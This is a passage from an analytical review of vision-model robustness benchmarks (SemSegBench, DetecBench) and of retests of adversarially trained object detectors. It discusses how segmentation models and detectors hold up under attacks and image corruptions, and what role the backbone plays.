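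Two comparisons in the benchmark's data could narrow down the explanation. Mask2Former with ResNet and Mask2Former with Swin share a head, and their GAM scores don't depend on the attack that gave misleading results for Mask2Former. On ADE20K, UPerNet with BEiT and UPerNet with InternImage also share a head, and both backbones are recent. These comparisons would be more informative than the overall contrast between the types, although pre-training could still differ within each pair.

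### Larger models are only somewhat more robust

Across all models, the number of parameters correlated moderately with the clean score and more weakly with ReM and GAM. SemSegBench concludes that design matters more than size, and that size has a much smaller effect than research on classifiers had suggested.

Part of the argument is weakly supported. The group's main example is Mask2Former, which has far fewer parameters than InternImage but scored higher under ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks. That comparison relies on PGD scores, but the retest contradicted the ℓ∞ scores and did not confirm the ℓ2 scores. The ℓ∞ test also could not have revealed an effect of model size, because the scores were nearly zero.

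The corruption results are better evidence, and the trend within a family differs from the trend across all models. On ADE20K, larger versions of every architecture except DeepLabV3 tended to do better under every corruption. On Cityscapes, most architectures showed a similar but weak trend, with DeepLabV3+ on ResNet-18 as an exception. On VOC, there was some correlation between size and performance, but the group considers the VOC models too few for a meaningful analysis.

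The correlation between size and robustness across all models can be weak even when size helps within each family. Suppose that family A has models with 10 and 50 million parameters that score 30 and 35 under corruption, and that family B has models with 60 and 100 million that score 20 and 25. The larger model scores five points higher in each family, but the correlation between size and score across all four models is negative. Differences between families in SemSegBench may well hide some of the benefit of size in this way.

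Some trends within families rest on more evidence than others. SegFormer and InternImage each come in six sizes on ADE20K, and Mask2Former has five backbones. DeepLabV3, DeepLabV3+ and PSPNet each have only two, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101. Any trend in these three families is a comparison of two models, so DeepLabV3's exception to the rule could be chance.

### Results on one dataset do not settle the ranking on another

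To see whether rankings carry over, the group compared the same backbone and head on ADE20K and Cityscapes, with separate training for each dataset. Going by the list of models, 22 pairs are available for both. The strength of the relation depended on what the group measured:

| Measure | Relation between ADE20K and Cityscapes |
|---|---|
| Clean mIoU | High correlation, no outliers |
| ReM, ℓ2 | Weak correlation |
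| ReM, ℓ∞ | Scores too close to zero to judge |
| GAM | Weak positive correlation |

From this, the group suggests that future studies need not spend computing time on testing many datasets, "especially" for clean performance. That advice is sound for clean performance, but the same results favor testing robustness on multiple datasets. Robustness correlates only weakly between datasets, so the most robust model on ADE20K may be average on Cityscapes.

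Several things could weaken the relation. The datasets differ in scenes and number of classes, and the same noise can do more damage on one dataset than on another, as Kamann and Rother found with Cityscapes and VOC. The corruption that determines GAM may also differ between ADE20K and Cityscapes. The larger Cityscapes images spread an ℓ2 perturbation over more pixels, which weakens the attack.

Chance differences between training runs are another possible cause, since the benchmark usually includes only one set of weights for each combination. In *Transferring Styles for Reduced Texture Bias and Improved Robustness in Semantic Segmentation*, robustness to corruption varied slightly more among DeepLabV3+ models than among SegFormers, which may mean that robustness is less stable in trained convolutional models. If so, some of the ResNet models in SemSegBench could rank differently if retrained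 with the same recipe. A small difference between two models on one dataset is therefore a weak reason to prefer one of them for a different dataset.

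## DetecBench: object detectors under attack and corruption

DetecBench, the detection half of the Mannheim group's 2025 benchmark pair, tests 61 object detectors in 4,087 evaluations. The group found that detectors that score higher on clean images also do better on corrupted ones, but that clean scores are poor predictors of performance under attack. The benchmark's summary score for corruption gives little support for the corruption result, because it is close to zero for every detector, but other work supports that result. The attack result is less certain, since the group used only general-purpose attacks and couldn't run them on one of the best models.

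### Which detectors the benchmark compares

Nearly all the results come from MS-COCO. The group found only two detectors trained on PASCAL VOC, Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet, both with ResNet-50. For COCO it mostly used weights that other developers had released, and trained a few models itself. The appendix lists 35 detector designs for COCO, which make 60 models when combined with their backbones. (With the two VOC models that makes 62, one more than the official count.)

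| Backbone | Type | COCO models | Query-based models among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 50, 101 | Convolutional | 29 | 7 |
| ResNeXt-101 | Convolutional | 14 | 0 |
| ConvNeXt-S, ConvNeXt-B | Convolutional | 6 | 1 |
| Swin-S, Swin-B | Transformer | 6 | 1 |
| Swin-L | Transformer | 5 | 4 |
| Total | | 60 | 13 |

S, B and L stand for small, base and large. The last column leaves out Sparse R-CNN, which starts from learned boxes somewhat similar to DETR's queries.

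Some of the newer designs matter most for the results. DINO, DDQ-DETR and Co-DETR are based on DETR (this DINO is not the pre-training method of the same name). GLIP and MM Grounding DINO take a text description of the objects to find, so they aren't limited to a fixed list of classes. RTMDet is a fast one-stage detector like YOLO.

DetecBench uses FGSM, BIM and PGD attacks under an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, with up to 20 steps of 0.01 for BIM and PGD. ReM is the lower of a detector's BIM and PGD scores after 20 steps. For corruption, DetecBench uses the 15 standard types and up to ten of the 3D corruptions by Kar and colleagues, all at severity 3. Two of the ten imitate video compression and took too much computing power to run on Conditional DETR and Co-DETR. GAM is therefore a detector's lowest score on the other 23 corruptions.

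### Clean scores and corruption

DetecBench reports a strong positive correlation between clean mAP and GAM. DDQ-DETR, DINO, GLIP and RTMDet did well on both measures with a Swin-B, Swin-L or ConvNeXt-B backbone. DDQ-DETR, DINO and Co-DETR with a ResNet-50 backbone had decent clean scores but performed very poorly under corruption.

When comparing GAM with ReM, the group notes that the GAM scores are too low to support much of a conclusion. The correlation between GAM and clean mAP is based on the same low scores, so it deserves some of the same caution.

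*Robust Onion* (Pathak, Karuppasamy and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence from six families of detectors that take text descriptions as input, including GLIP and MM Grounding DINO. It measures the share of a detector's clean score that remains on degraded images, the same ratio as rPC but for one corruption at a time. This share rose roughly in line with the clean score, so the link goes beyond the automatic tendency of raw clean and corrupted scores to rise together.

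The table shows some of the DetecBench results on COCO images pixelated by shrinking and then enlarging them. GLEE and YOLO-World are two of the other model families. EVA-02 is a large vision transformer.

| Detector | Backbone | Clean mAP | Pixelated mAP | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO-World-XL | Convolutional | 47.5 | 12.6 | 27% |
| GLEE-Lite | ResNet-50 | 55.0 | 28.4 | 52% |
| GLIP-T | Swin-T | 46.6 | 26.2 | 56% |
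| MM Grounding DINO-T | Swin-T | 50.6 | 29.3 | 58% |
| GLIP-L | Swin-L | 51.2 | 34.2 | 67% |
| MM Grounding DINO-B | Swin-B | 52.5 | 35.7 | 68% |
| GLEE-Plus | Swin-L | 60.4 | 41.9 | 69% |
| GLEE-Pro | EVA-02 | 62.0 | 52.8 | 85% |

The clean score still only roughly predicts the score on corrupted images. GLEE-Lite scores higher than GLIP-L on clean images but almost six points lower on pixelated ones.

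The share of its score that a detector keeps also depends on the dataset. Pathak and colleagues found that under strong pixelation, detectors kept about 60% of their score on ODinW-13, a collection of 13 smaller datasets, nearly twice the share they kept on COCO. About 42% of COCO's objects are very small, compared with about 10% of ODinW-13's, and half of ODinW-13's images contain just one object. DetecBench's results may therefore look worse than they would on simpler images.

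### Why every detector's lowest score is near zero

Under most corruptions, detectors in DetecBench scored well below their clean performance but still reasonably well. Under 3D fog and the two 3D motion blurs, they failed almost completely. The XY blur imitates a camera moving sideways or up and down, and the Z blur imitates one moving forwards or backwards. GAM is a model's lowest score across corruptions, so these three determine it for nearly every model. The group kept them because it considers them very realistic, and concludes that the low scores show "an almost complete lack of generalization", even in Co-DETR and MM Grounding DINO.

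This conclusion seems too strong, because the ordinary 2D versions of fog and motion blur do far less damage. *Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors* (2024) tested three detectors on them, including the original Grounding DINO, on which MM Grounding DINO is based:

| COCO images | OWL-ViT | YOLO-World | Grounding DINO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2D fog, severity 3 | 18.6 | 21.5 | 23.0 |
| 2D fog, severity 5 | 15.4 | 19.6 | 21.9 |
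| 2D motion blur, severity 3 | 12.0 | 11.0 | 16.0 |
| 2D motion blur, severity 5 | 5.5 | 2.8 | 10.6 |

The 3D versions are meant to be about as strong as the 2D ones. At each severity, Kar and colleagues adjusted 3D fog and motion blur until the images had the same average SSIM as under the 2D version. SSIM measures how similar two images are in local structure. Geometry could make the 3D versions somewhat harder at the same SSIM, but it's surprising that detectors of such different designs all drop to nearly zero.

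The 3D corruptions may be stronger on COCO than intended. Kar and colleagues matched the severities on Taskonomy, a dataset of building interiors with depth measurements, and DetecBench's description mentions no new calibration for COCO. The MiDaS depth predictions for COCO are relative, not in metres, so someone has to choose a scale, and fog is very sensitive to that choice. With $\beta$ = 0.02 per metre, an object 30 metres away keeps 55% of its own light, but it would keep only 5% if the chosen scale placed it at 150 metres.

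For motion blur, another possibility is that the objects move. The virtual camera's movement can displace them in the merged image, while the true boxes presumably stay where they were. If an object of width $w$ ends up shifted sideways by $s$, then even a perfect box around its new position overlaps the old one with

$$\mathrm{IoU}=\frac{w-s}{w+s},$$

which falls to 0.5 when the shift is a third of the width. For an object 30 pixels wide, a shift of more than 10 pixels would turn a correct detection into a false alarm at every threshold that COCO uses. Drawing the original boxes on some of the blurred images would show whether this happens.

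Two tests by Kar and colleagues support the realism of their method, but neither is conclusive for COCO. They first compared their images with ones made in Adobe After Effects, a professional visual-effects program. A model's errors on the two sets had a correlation of 0.80, but this test covered only near and far focus. They also compared three corruptions made with predicted depth and with true depth on Replica, another set of indoor scenes, where the errors had a correlation of 0.79. A correlation can be high even if one version is consistently much stronger than the other.

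Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* that the same severity level can also degrade images by very different amounts depending on the corruption. They found that the five levels are unevenly spaced even within the standard set, and that for some corruptions the measured distortion doesn't rise steadily with severity. They recommend reporting SSIM and two similar measures next to each level. Doing this for DetecBench would show whether 3D fog and 2D fog are comparable at severity 3. Until then, the average over corruptions is a better basis for comparing detectors than GAM.

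### Do 3D corruptions add anything?

Across all the detectors, average scores under 2D and 3D corruptions correlated very strongly. The group therefore suggests that developers who only want to compare detectors can skip the 3D tests, which take much more computing, unless they are working on 3D fog or motion blur.

The correlation is evidence about the averages, but only weak evidence about the corruptions that depend most on geometry. If a detector scores about zero on three of the eight 3D corruptions in GAM, its average over all eight is about five eighths of its average over the other five. Those five are near focus, far focus and the three noise types, so it isn't surprising that a detector's score on them follows its score on 2D blur and noise.

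Kar and colleagues had reported much less overlap between the two sets. One model's errors under a 2D and a 3D corruption had an average correlation of 0.30, about the same as under two corruptions from the same set. The two findings are compatible because Kar and colleagues compared how one model estimated surface directions under different corruptions, whereas DetecBench compares many models. The same detector can be the best under both fog and blur even if the images that are hard under fog are easy under blur.

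Training for robustness may weaken the link between results on 2D and 3D corruptions. On ImageNet, Kar and colleagues found similar overall trends under both, but not for every training method. A classifier trained with ANT beat one trained with AugMix on 2D corruptions, but the two did about equally well on 3D ones. Adding DeepAugment to AugMix also helped much more on 2D corruptions than on 3D ones. DetecBench's detectors had no such training, so its advice to skip the 3D tests may not suit developers who train on 2D corruptions and want to know whether the gains carry over.

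### Clean scores and attacks

The paper is inconsistent about whether detectors with higher clean mAP resist attacks better. It first describes a weak positive correlation between clean mAP and ReM, then concludes that there is none. Either way, clean mAP would be a poor guide for choosing a detector that resists attacks.

Under FGSM, though, scores correlated highly with clean scores for most detectors, probably because FGSM takes only one step and leaves more of the score intact. If three detectors score 30, 40 and 50 on clean images and FGSM halves each score, their order stays the same. If PGD instead reduces all three scores to between 1 and 3, small differences in how efficiently it attacks each detector could change the order completely. The strength of the attack therefore affects whether detectors with higher clean scores appear more robust.

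The group also found that the detectors' scores mostly stopped falling after about ten steps of BIM or PGD, and takes this as a sign that 20 steps are enough. More steps of the same attack would so add little, but both attacks work by raising the detector's training loss, and an attack that targets a different loss might lower mAP further. *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers* (2025) and *Corrupting Attention* (2026) describe attacks that are designed for query-based detectors and beat earlier attacks. ReM could therefore be too high for some detectors, and by different amounts for different designs.

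The paper lists MM Grounding DINO among the detectors that are relatively reliable under attack, but later states that the group lacked the computing power to attack it. The later statement is more specific and probably correct. Its wording is ambiguous and may also apply to Co-DETR.

The group considers these two detectors the best on clean and corrupted images. If either is missing from the attack results, the claim that robustness to attack and robustness to corruption are unrelated is based on a sample that lacks at least one of the strongest detectors. GAM's near-zero scores weaken that claim further.

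### Missed objects and invented objects

Corruptions and attacks seem to make detectors fail in different ways. In the group's example, which uses one COCO image, Deformable DETR with a ConvNeXt-S backbone missed most of the objects and misplaced boxes under zoom blur and 3D fog. Under PGD, it reported objects that weren't there.

One image can't establish a general pattern, but the difference makes sense. Blur and fog remove details that a detector needs, so its confidence drops. PGD raises the training loss, which it can easily do by making the detector report objects that aren't there, since most of the detector's queries or grid locations correspond to no object.

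mAP counts both kinds of failure without telling them apart. Take an image set with two cars. A detector that misses one car and makes no other mistakes has an AP of about 0.50 for cars. Another detector finds both cars, with confidences of 0.9 and 0.8, but also reports eight nonexistent cars with a confidence of 0.95. Its precision is 1/9 when it reaches the first real car and 2/10 when it reaches the second, so its AP is 0.20. The second detector has the lower score although it misses nothing. For a self-driving system, the first failure could mean hitting a car and the second braking for no reason, so a count of missed and invented objects would be a useful addition to the benchmark.

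The group checked whether its results depend on object size. COCO's separate mAP scores for small, medium and large objects correlated highly with overall mAP across detectors, both on clean images and under two randomly chosen corruptions (2D fog and 3D low light), so a detector that is better overall tends to be better at every size. The loss in performance can still differ by size, and Pathak and colleagues found that detectors kept much more of their performance on large objects than on small ones.

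### Backbone type

DetecBench finds that transformer backbones do only marginally better than convolutional ones on clean images and under attack. On corrupted images, transformers do clearly better, except that ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional backbone, roughly matches them.

As in the segmentation benchmark, much of the difference could be due to the age of the backbones. Of the 49 COCO models with convolutional backbones, 43 use a ResNet or ResNeXt, which are five or six years older than Swin. The most important exception is ConvNeXt-B, a modern convolutional backbone that does nearly as well, but only one trained model uses it, an RTMDet detector.

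DetecBench also allows a better comparison of convolutional and transformer backbones, which the group doesn't analyse separately. It includes Cascade R-CNN, Deformable DETR, PAA, Sparse R-CNN and TOOD with both ConvNeXt-S and Swin-S, and RTMDet with both ConvNeXt-B and Swin-B. In each of these six pairs, the detector is the same and the backbones are similar in age and size. The group mentions only ConvNeXt-B as an exception, which may mean that the five detectors with ConvNeXt-S did worse than their Swin counterparts. If so, transformers would have an advantage that age can't explain, though differences in pre-training could contribute to it.

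There is good evidence that the backbone itself is important. Pathak and colleagues found that detectors with similar backbones were about equally robust, with three exceptions among 23, even when the rest of the design and the pre-training data differed. Under each corruption, the Swin-L versions of GLIP, MM Grounding DINO and GLEE kept shares of their clean COCO scores that were within 15 percentage points of one another.

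### Anchors and queries

The group also compared detectors by how they propose boxes. Many older detectors adjust anchors, which are preset boxes of several sizes and shapes at each location. Anchor-free detectors predict boxes directly from points such as an object's centre or corners. Query-based detectors need neither anchors nor these points.

Query-based detectors scored highest on clean images, but they did no better than the others under attack and corruption unless they had a large Swin backbone. *COCO-O* (2023), a benchmark of natural changes such as unusual styles and weather, similarly found that query-based designs did not improve robustness and might even reduce it. It also found that the backbone mattered more than the head.

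This agreement helps because DetecBench alone is poorly suited to the question. None of its 13 query-based models use ResNet-101 or ResNeXt-101, the backbones of 32 of the other 47 models. Four of the 13 use Swin-L, which otherwise appears only in GLIP. The comparison is fairer among the models that use ResNet-50, which include seven query-based models and three others (DDOD-ATSS, Double Heads and Dynamic R-CNN). The comparison between one-stage and two-stage detectors has a different flaw, which is that RetinaNet is mislabelled.

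The appendix singles out TOOD, a one-stage detector trained so that its most confident boxes are also its most accurate. It reports that TOOD performs well under corruption, but that its performance under attack depends on its backbone. Its ReM is relatively high with Swin-B and among the lowest with ConvNeXt-B.

The detector that the passage calls TOOD is probably RTMDet. RTMDet is the only detector in the benchmark's list with the base versions of Swin and ConvNeXt, while TOOD is listed only with the small versions. The passage also calls TOOD a YOLO-series method, which fits RTMDet. RTMDet is one of the detectors praised in the main text for its results under corruption.

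Changing only the backbone moved the detector, whichever it was, from a relatively high ReM to one of the lowest, so detection method alone can't explain robustness to attack. If it was RTMDet, the ConvNeXt-B version that nearly matched transformers under corruption did far worse than the Swin-B version under attack. That would be the benchmark's clearest sign that robustness to corruption and robustness to attack are separate. PGD could also be attacking Swin-B less efficiently, as it did Mask2Former, which the group could check with the same kind of retest.

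### The number of parameters

Larger detectors did moderately better on clean images, under BIM and PGD attacks, and under corruption. DDQ-DETR, DINO and Co-DETR were generally best with their larger backbone, and CenterNet with the small ResNet-18 was consistently poor. Under FGSM, size and score showed no correlation. DetecBench concludes that design matters more than size, the same conclusion the group reached for segmentation.

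DetecBench can't really separate the effect of backbone size from that of backbone type. In DDQ-DETR, DINO and Co-DETR, the larger backbone is Swin-L and the smaller is ResNet-50, so size and type change together. No detector comes with two sizes of Swin or of ConvNeXt. The only comparisons of size within a similar type of backbone are between ResNet-101 and ResNeXt-101, which also differ in design.

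Pathak and colleagues have more suitable data and found a larger effect. The correlation between a detector's total size and the share of its clean COCO score that it kept was 0.68 for pixelation, 0.77 for motion blur and 0.78 for air turbulence. The clearest single comparison is between the T and B versions of MM Grounding DINO in the table above, because they had the same pre-training data. Going from Swin-T to Swin-B added only 1.9 points on clean images but 6.4 on pixelated ones.

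However, the benefit seems to level off. Under turbulence and motion blur, Swin-L was at most slightly more robust than Swin-B, which has less than half as many parameters. EVA-02 was about as robust as Swin-L. Pathak and colleagues attribute this to depth, since Swin-L and EVA-02 both have 24 blocks of layers. They list Swin-B with 12 blocks, but the standard version has 24, which would fit their explanation better.

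DetecBench's moderate correlation could come from a mix of these effects. Size probably helps up to about Swin-B, and beyond that backbone type and training may matter more.

### Why detection and segmentation seem to disagree

The group presents the relation between clean performance and robustness to attack as a major difference between segmentation and detection. For segmentation, it reports that clean performance, robustness to attack and robustness to corruption are all correlated. For detection, it finds a correlation only between clean performance and robustness to corruption.

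| Relation | Segmentation | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Clean score and corruption | Positive, strength unclear | Strong |
| Clean score and ℓ∞ attacks (BIM, PGD and variants) | None, because scores are near zero | Weak or none |
| Clean score and FGSM | Not reported | High for most models |
| Clean score and ℓ2 attacks | Strong | Not reported |
| Size and corruption | Weak | Moderate |
| Transformers better under corruption | Yes | Yes, except for ConvNeXt-B |

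Most of this difference comes from the choice of attack. In both tasks, scores under attack are linked to clean scores when the attack is mild. For segmentation, the strong correlation appears only under ℓ2 attacks with a tiny budget, while detection shows a link under FGSM. Neither task shows a clear link under iterative ℓ∞ attacks at 8/255, the only attacks that both halves have in common. DetecBench reports no ℓ2 attacks, and running them on detectors would show whether the tasks differ at all in this respect.

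The GAM scores for segmentation and detection aren't comparable either, because only the detection version includes the three corruptions that bring nearly every detector's performance close to zero.

SemSegBench and DetecBench differ on transformers because they include different models. SemSegBench didn't include ConvNeXt, so it couldn't have found the exception that DetecBench found. Once someone analyses the six matched pairs in DetecBench, they should be stronger evidence about transformers than SemSegBench's conclusion.

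## Retesting detectors trained to resist attacks, and the role of the backbone

None of the detectors in DetecBench were trained to resist attacks. A smaller set of papers covers detectors that were, but some of the best-known results did not hold up when retested. In *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*, Li, Chen and Hu (2023) attacked three published defences with smaller steps than earlier papers had used. One defence had no robustness, and the other two did no better than plain adversarial training. They then got much better results by starting from a backbone already adversarially trained on ImageNet, as PIR-AT does for segmentation. They conclude that the backbone matters more than the head for resisting attacks. Their evidence is good for the kind of attack they trained against, but later tests with other attacks show large differences between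 heads.

### Attacking the parts of a detector's loss

A detector has to get both the class and the box right, and its training loss has a term for each. For an image with $K$ objects,

$$L_d=\sum_{i=1}^{K} l_{cls}(\hat y_i,y_i)+\sum_{i=1}^{K} l_{reg}(\hat b_i,b_i),$$

where $l_{cls}$ compares the predicted class with the true one (usually by cross-entropy) and $l_{reg}$ compares the coordinates of the predicted box with those of the true box. Li and colleagues used three attacks, all run with PGD:

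- $A_{cls}$ raises only the class term.
- $A_{reg}$ raises only the box term.
- $A_{cwa}$ raises both, but weights the objects by class, so that nine cars don't drown out a single pedestrian.

Suppose a detector gives a car a probability of 0.9 and a box with an IoU of 0.8. $A_{cls}$ lowers that probability until another class or the background scores higher. $A_{reg}$ moves the box away from the car, but the detection still counts until the IoU drops below the usual threshold of 0.5. That tolerance may be why $A_{reg}$ damages adversarially trained detectors much less than $A_{cls}$ does.

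The three defences date from 2019 to 2022. MTD creates its training attacks from the larger of the two terms for each object. CWAT (class-wise adversarial training) trains on $A_{cwa}$. AARD, also known as RobustDet, changes the network itself by adding a discriminator that classifies images as clean or attacked, and convolutions whose weights depend on the discriminator's output.

### What changed with a smaller step

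Earlier papers had tested these defences with FGSM and with a version of PGD whose step was as large as the budget. Li and colleagues used 20 steps, each a quarter of the budget, which was the most damaging of the four step sizes they tried. With a budget of 8 and a step of 8, an attack that starts from the clean image can only move a pixel value to −8, 0 or +8 relative to the original. With a step of 2, it can reach nine levels and correct a bad move in smaller increments.

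The table gives their AP50 scores (average precision at an IoU threshold of 0.50) on PASCAL VOC at 8/255. SSD is an early one-stage detector, and "robust backbone" refers to the group's own recipe.

| Training | SSD, clean | SSD, $A_{cls}$ | SSD, $A_{reg}$ | Faster R-CNN, clean | Faster R-CNN, $A_{cls}$ | Faster R-CNN, $A_{reg}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.2 | 1.3 | 5.3 | 80.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
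| AARD | 75.4 | 0.7 | 3.9 | – | – | – |
| MTD | 55.3 | 19.6 | 38.1 | 60.0 | 18.2 | 39.7 |
| CWAT | 54.2 | 21.0 | 38.5 | 58.2 | 19.1 | 39.8 |
| Plain adversarial training | 54.8 | 20.7 | 37.7 | 58.5 | 19.0 | 40.3 |
| MTD, robust backbone | 58.3 | 25.1 | 44.5 | 70.0 | 30.8 | 51.4 |
| CWAT, robust backbone | 57.4 | 27.7 | 44.9 | 69.0 | 32.2 | 51.7 |
| Plain, robust backbone | 58.2 | 25.2 | 44.8 | 69.7 | 32.2 | 51.8 |

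The AARD paper reported an AP50 of 41.5 under $A_{cls}$. Using its released code and weights and the same budget, Li and colleagues changed only the step size and got 0.7, which is worse than an ordinary SSD. They found that the discriminator recognised only large perturbations, so several small updates evaded detection.

AARD's clean score was a warning sign. It was 75.4, close to the ordinary SSD's 76.2, while every SSD with real robustness lost between 18 and 22 points. Halmosi and colleagues had become suspicious of segmentation defences because their clean scores also barely fell. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) still repeats the original claim, describing RobustDet as better than MTD and CWAT on both clean and attacked images.

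MTD and CWAT do make detectors more robust, but their special losses add nothing measurable to plain adversarial training.

The new scores are also upper bounds. The attacks ran for only 20 steps, which is few compared with the segmentation attacks, and combining several attacks image by image, as SEA does for segmentation, would probably lower the scores further. *LipSSD* (Lébé, Prudent and colleagues, 2026) provides some independent support for $A_{cls}$ as a test. It ran six attacks on two SSDs trained with MTD, this time under ℓ2 budgets and with 40 or more steps. $A_{cls}$ gave the lowest score on one and the second-lowest on the other.

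### The recipe

Li and colleagues left the detectors' structure alone and changed how they train:

1. The backbone comes from an ImageNet classifier with adversarial training. The group downloaded one. Producing one takes about three or four times as long as ordinary pre-training.
2. The whole detector then trains on attacked images with the AdamW optimiser. The backbone's learning rate is a tenth of the usual one, so that it keeps the robustness it already has.
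3. A method called FreeAT creates the attacked images cheaply.

Adversarial training with ten PGD steps needs ten passes through the network to build the attack before each weight update. FreeAT computes the gradients for the image and the weights in the same pass and updates both. It uses each batch four times in a row and carries the perturbation over, so the attack still builds up over several steps. Dividing the number of epochs by four keeps the total computation close to that of non-adversarial training. Ten-step PGD training took roughly ten times the computation and reached almost the same AP50 under $A_{cls}$ (32.4, against 32.2 for FreeAT).

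The number of repeats affects the balance between clean and attacked scores. With two repeats, Faster R-CNN scored 75.7 on clean images and 25.7 under $A_{cls}$. With six, it scored 64.7 and 31.1, both lower than with four.

The next table shows Faster R-CNN's results on VOC when the group changed one factor at a time. All rows use plain adversarial training.

| Backbone starts from | Optimiser | Backbone learning rate | Clean | $A_{cls}$ |
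|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet classifier | AdamW | Full | 48.4 | 18.3 |
| Ordinary VOC detector | AdamW | Full | 54.2 | 20.0 |
| Robust ImageNet classifier | AdamW | Full | 54.2 | 21.2 |
| Robust ImageNet classifier | AdamW | One fifth | 63.4 | 28.5 |
| Robust ImageNet classifier | AdamW | One tenth | 69.7 | 32.2 |
| Robust ImageNet classifier | AdamW | One hundredth | 67.5 | 30.8 |
| Robust ImageNet classifier | AdamW | Zero (frozen) | 64.5 | 30.0 |
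| Robust ImageNet classifier | SGD | Full | 64.7 | 29.0 |
| Robust ImageNet classifier | SGD | One tenth | 67.9 | 31.1 |

The detector with the frozen backbone reached 30.0, most of the way to the best result, even though the backbone never trained on an attacked VOC image. Robust features from ImageNet classification evidently carry over to detection almost unchanged, but they are easy to lose. With AdamW at the full learning rate, the robust backbone improved the result by only about one point over an ordinary one, presumably because training overwrote it. With SGD at the full rate, most of the benefit survived, so the right learning rate depends on the optimiser.

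Longer training doesn't explain the gains. When the group trained from an ordinary backbone for up to ten times as long, robustness levelled off far below the recipe's result. Doubling the recipe's own schedule raised the clean score by 0.4 but lowered the score under $A_{cls}$ from 32.2 to 31.2, although the paper describes "modest gains" from this.

### Three heads on one backbone

To compare heads, Li and colleagues trained three very different detectors on COCO, all with a ResNet-50 backbone: the two-stage Faster R-CNN, the anchor-free one-stage FCOS, and DN-DETR, a version of DETR that trains faster. The attack budget was 4/255, and the scores are again AP50.

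| Detector | Training | Clean | $A_{cls}$ | $A_{reg}$ | $A_{cwa}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | Ordinary | 62.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Faster R-CNN | Adversarial, ordinary backbone | 41.2 | 18.6 | 33.7 | 22.1 |
| Faster R-CNN | Adversarial, robust backbone | 49.3 | 25.5 | 40.5 | 29.3 |
| FCOS | Ordinary | 60.9 | 1.4 | 4.8 | 1.4 |
| FCOS | Adversarial, ordinary backbone | 35.6 | 17.7 | 33.9 | 16.6 |
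| FCOS | Adversarial, robust backbone | 46.6 | 25.2 | 44.4 | 24.0 |
| DN-DETR | Ordinary | 61.9 | 0.2 | 6.4 | 0.5 |
| DN-DETR | Adversarial, ordinary backbone | 44.8 | 18.4 | 43.6 | 17.5 |
| DN-DETR | Adversarial, robust backbone | 49.1 | 27.7 | 43.8 | 27.4 |

The robust backbone added 7 to 9 points under $A_{cls}$ and improved every clean score. The only case where it hardly helped was DN-DETR under $A_{reg}$.

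With the robust backbone, the three detectors scored 25.5, 25.2 and 27.7 under $A_{cls}$, and the group concludes that the head may not be critical once the backbone is robust. The scores were just as close with the ordinary backbone, so the similarity doesn't depend on the robust one. The scores differ more under $A_{cwa}$, from 24.0 for FCOS to 29.3 for Faster R-CNN. The detectors' lowest scores across the three attacks, which ReM would use, are 25.5, 24.0 and 27.4, which suggests that the choice of head changes the score by about three points.

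### Three backbones under the same heads

Changing the backbone made a larger difference. ConvNeXt-T has about as many parameters as ResNet-50, and the group had two versions of it, adversarially pre-trained with different recipes. The last three columns give AP50 on COCO under $A_{cls}$.

| Backbone | ImageNet accuracy under AutoAttack | Faster R-CNN | FCOS | DN-DETR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 36.4% | 25.5 | 25.2 | 27.7 |
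| ConvNeXt-T, weaker pre-training | 44.4% | 29.8 | 29.5 | 28.9 |
| ConvNeXt-T, stronger pre-training | 48.8% | 32.4 | 31.7 | 32.0 |

Replacing ResNet-50 with the better ConvNeXt-T added 6.9, 6.5 and 4.3 points. The detectors also improved on clean images, but this explains only part of the gain, because the share of the clean score they kept under attack rose from 52–56% to 58–62%.

Part of this gain comes from better pre-training, not architecture. Between the two ConvNeXt-T rows, which have the same design, it added 2.2 to 3.1 points, most of the total gain for DN-DETR. The gain seems to depend on how robust the backbone already is as a classifier. For Faster R-CNN and FCOS, each extra point of ImageNet accuracy under attack went with roughly half a point of AP50 under attack. Three backbones are too few to establish a rule, but someone choosing a backbone could reasonably start by comparing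 ImageNet accuracy under attack.

The comparison between heads and backbones is also somewhat uneven. The three heads are all good and have similar clean scores, while the backbones differ by 12 points in robustness before detection training begins. The backbones, unlike the heads, were also adversarially pre-trained on a huge dataset. The experiments show that using a robust backbone is a very effective way to make a detector robust, but they don't show that heads can't matter.

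Li and colleagues tested their conclusion by moving computation from the head to the backbone. They added three blocks to ConvNeXt-T, cut the heads of Faster R-CNN and FCOS from 256 channels to 192, and removed three of the six encoder layers in DN-DETR. Scores under $A_{cls}$ rose by 0.9, 1.6 and 0.8 points, and the detectors ran slightly faster. Clean scores also rose, by 1.1, 1.2 and 1.0 points, so the change seems to have made the detectors slightly better overall. The group didn't test a deeper backbone with the original head, so it is unclear whether shrinking the head contributed to the gains.

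### What the attacks still break

Small objects remain a serious weakness even in the best of these detectors. Under $A_{cls}$, mAP for small objects was between 5.3 and 6.4 with ResNet-50, and between 6.9 and 9.0 with ConvNeXt-T and the redesigned models. Attacks also reduce accuracy by a larger share on small objects than on large ones, so the group's claim that accuracy by object size follows the same pattern before and after attack is true only of the ranking. With ResNet-50, the three detectors kept about 40% of their clean score on small objects and 55% on large ones. Halmosi and colleagues found the same kind of loss in segmentation.

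The group also sorted the errors by type with the standard COCO analysis tool. For all three detectors, most of the errors the attack added were missed objects and detections of objects that weren't there. This is firmer evidence than DetecBench's single example image, and it shows that an attack can cause both kinds of failure at once.

### Stopping a perturbation early

Li and colleagues suggest that the backbone matters because a perturbation grows as it passes through the layers, and later layers can do little to repair the damage if the early ones let it grow. To test this, they split a ResNet-50 classifier into two halves with about equal numbers of parameters and adversarially trained one half while freezing the other. Accuracy under PGD on a 100-class subset of ImageNet was 38.6% when they trained the early half and 9.9% when they trained the late half. The result fits their explanation,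 but the experiment used a classifier, and both halves would be part of a detector's backbone.

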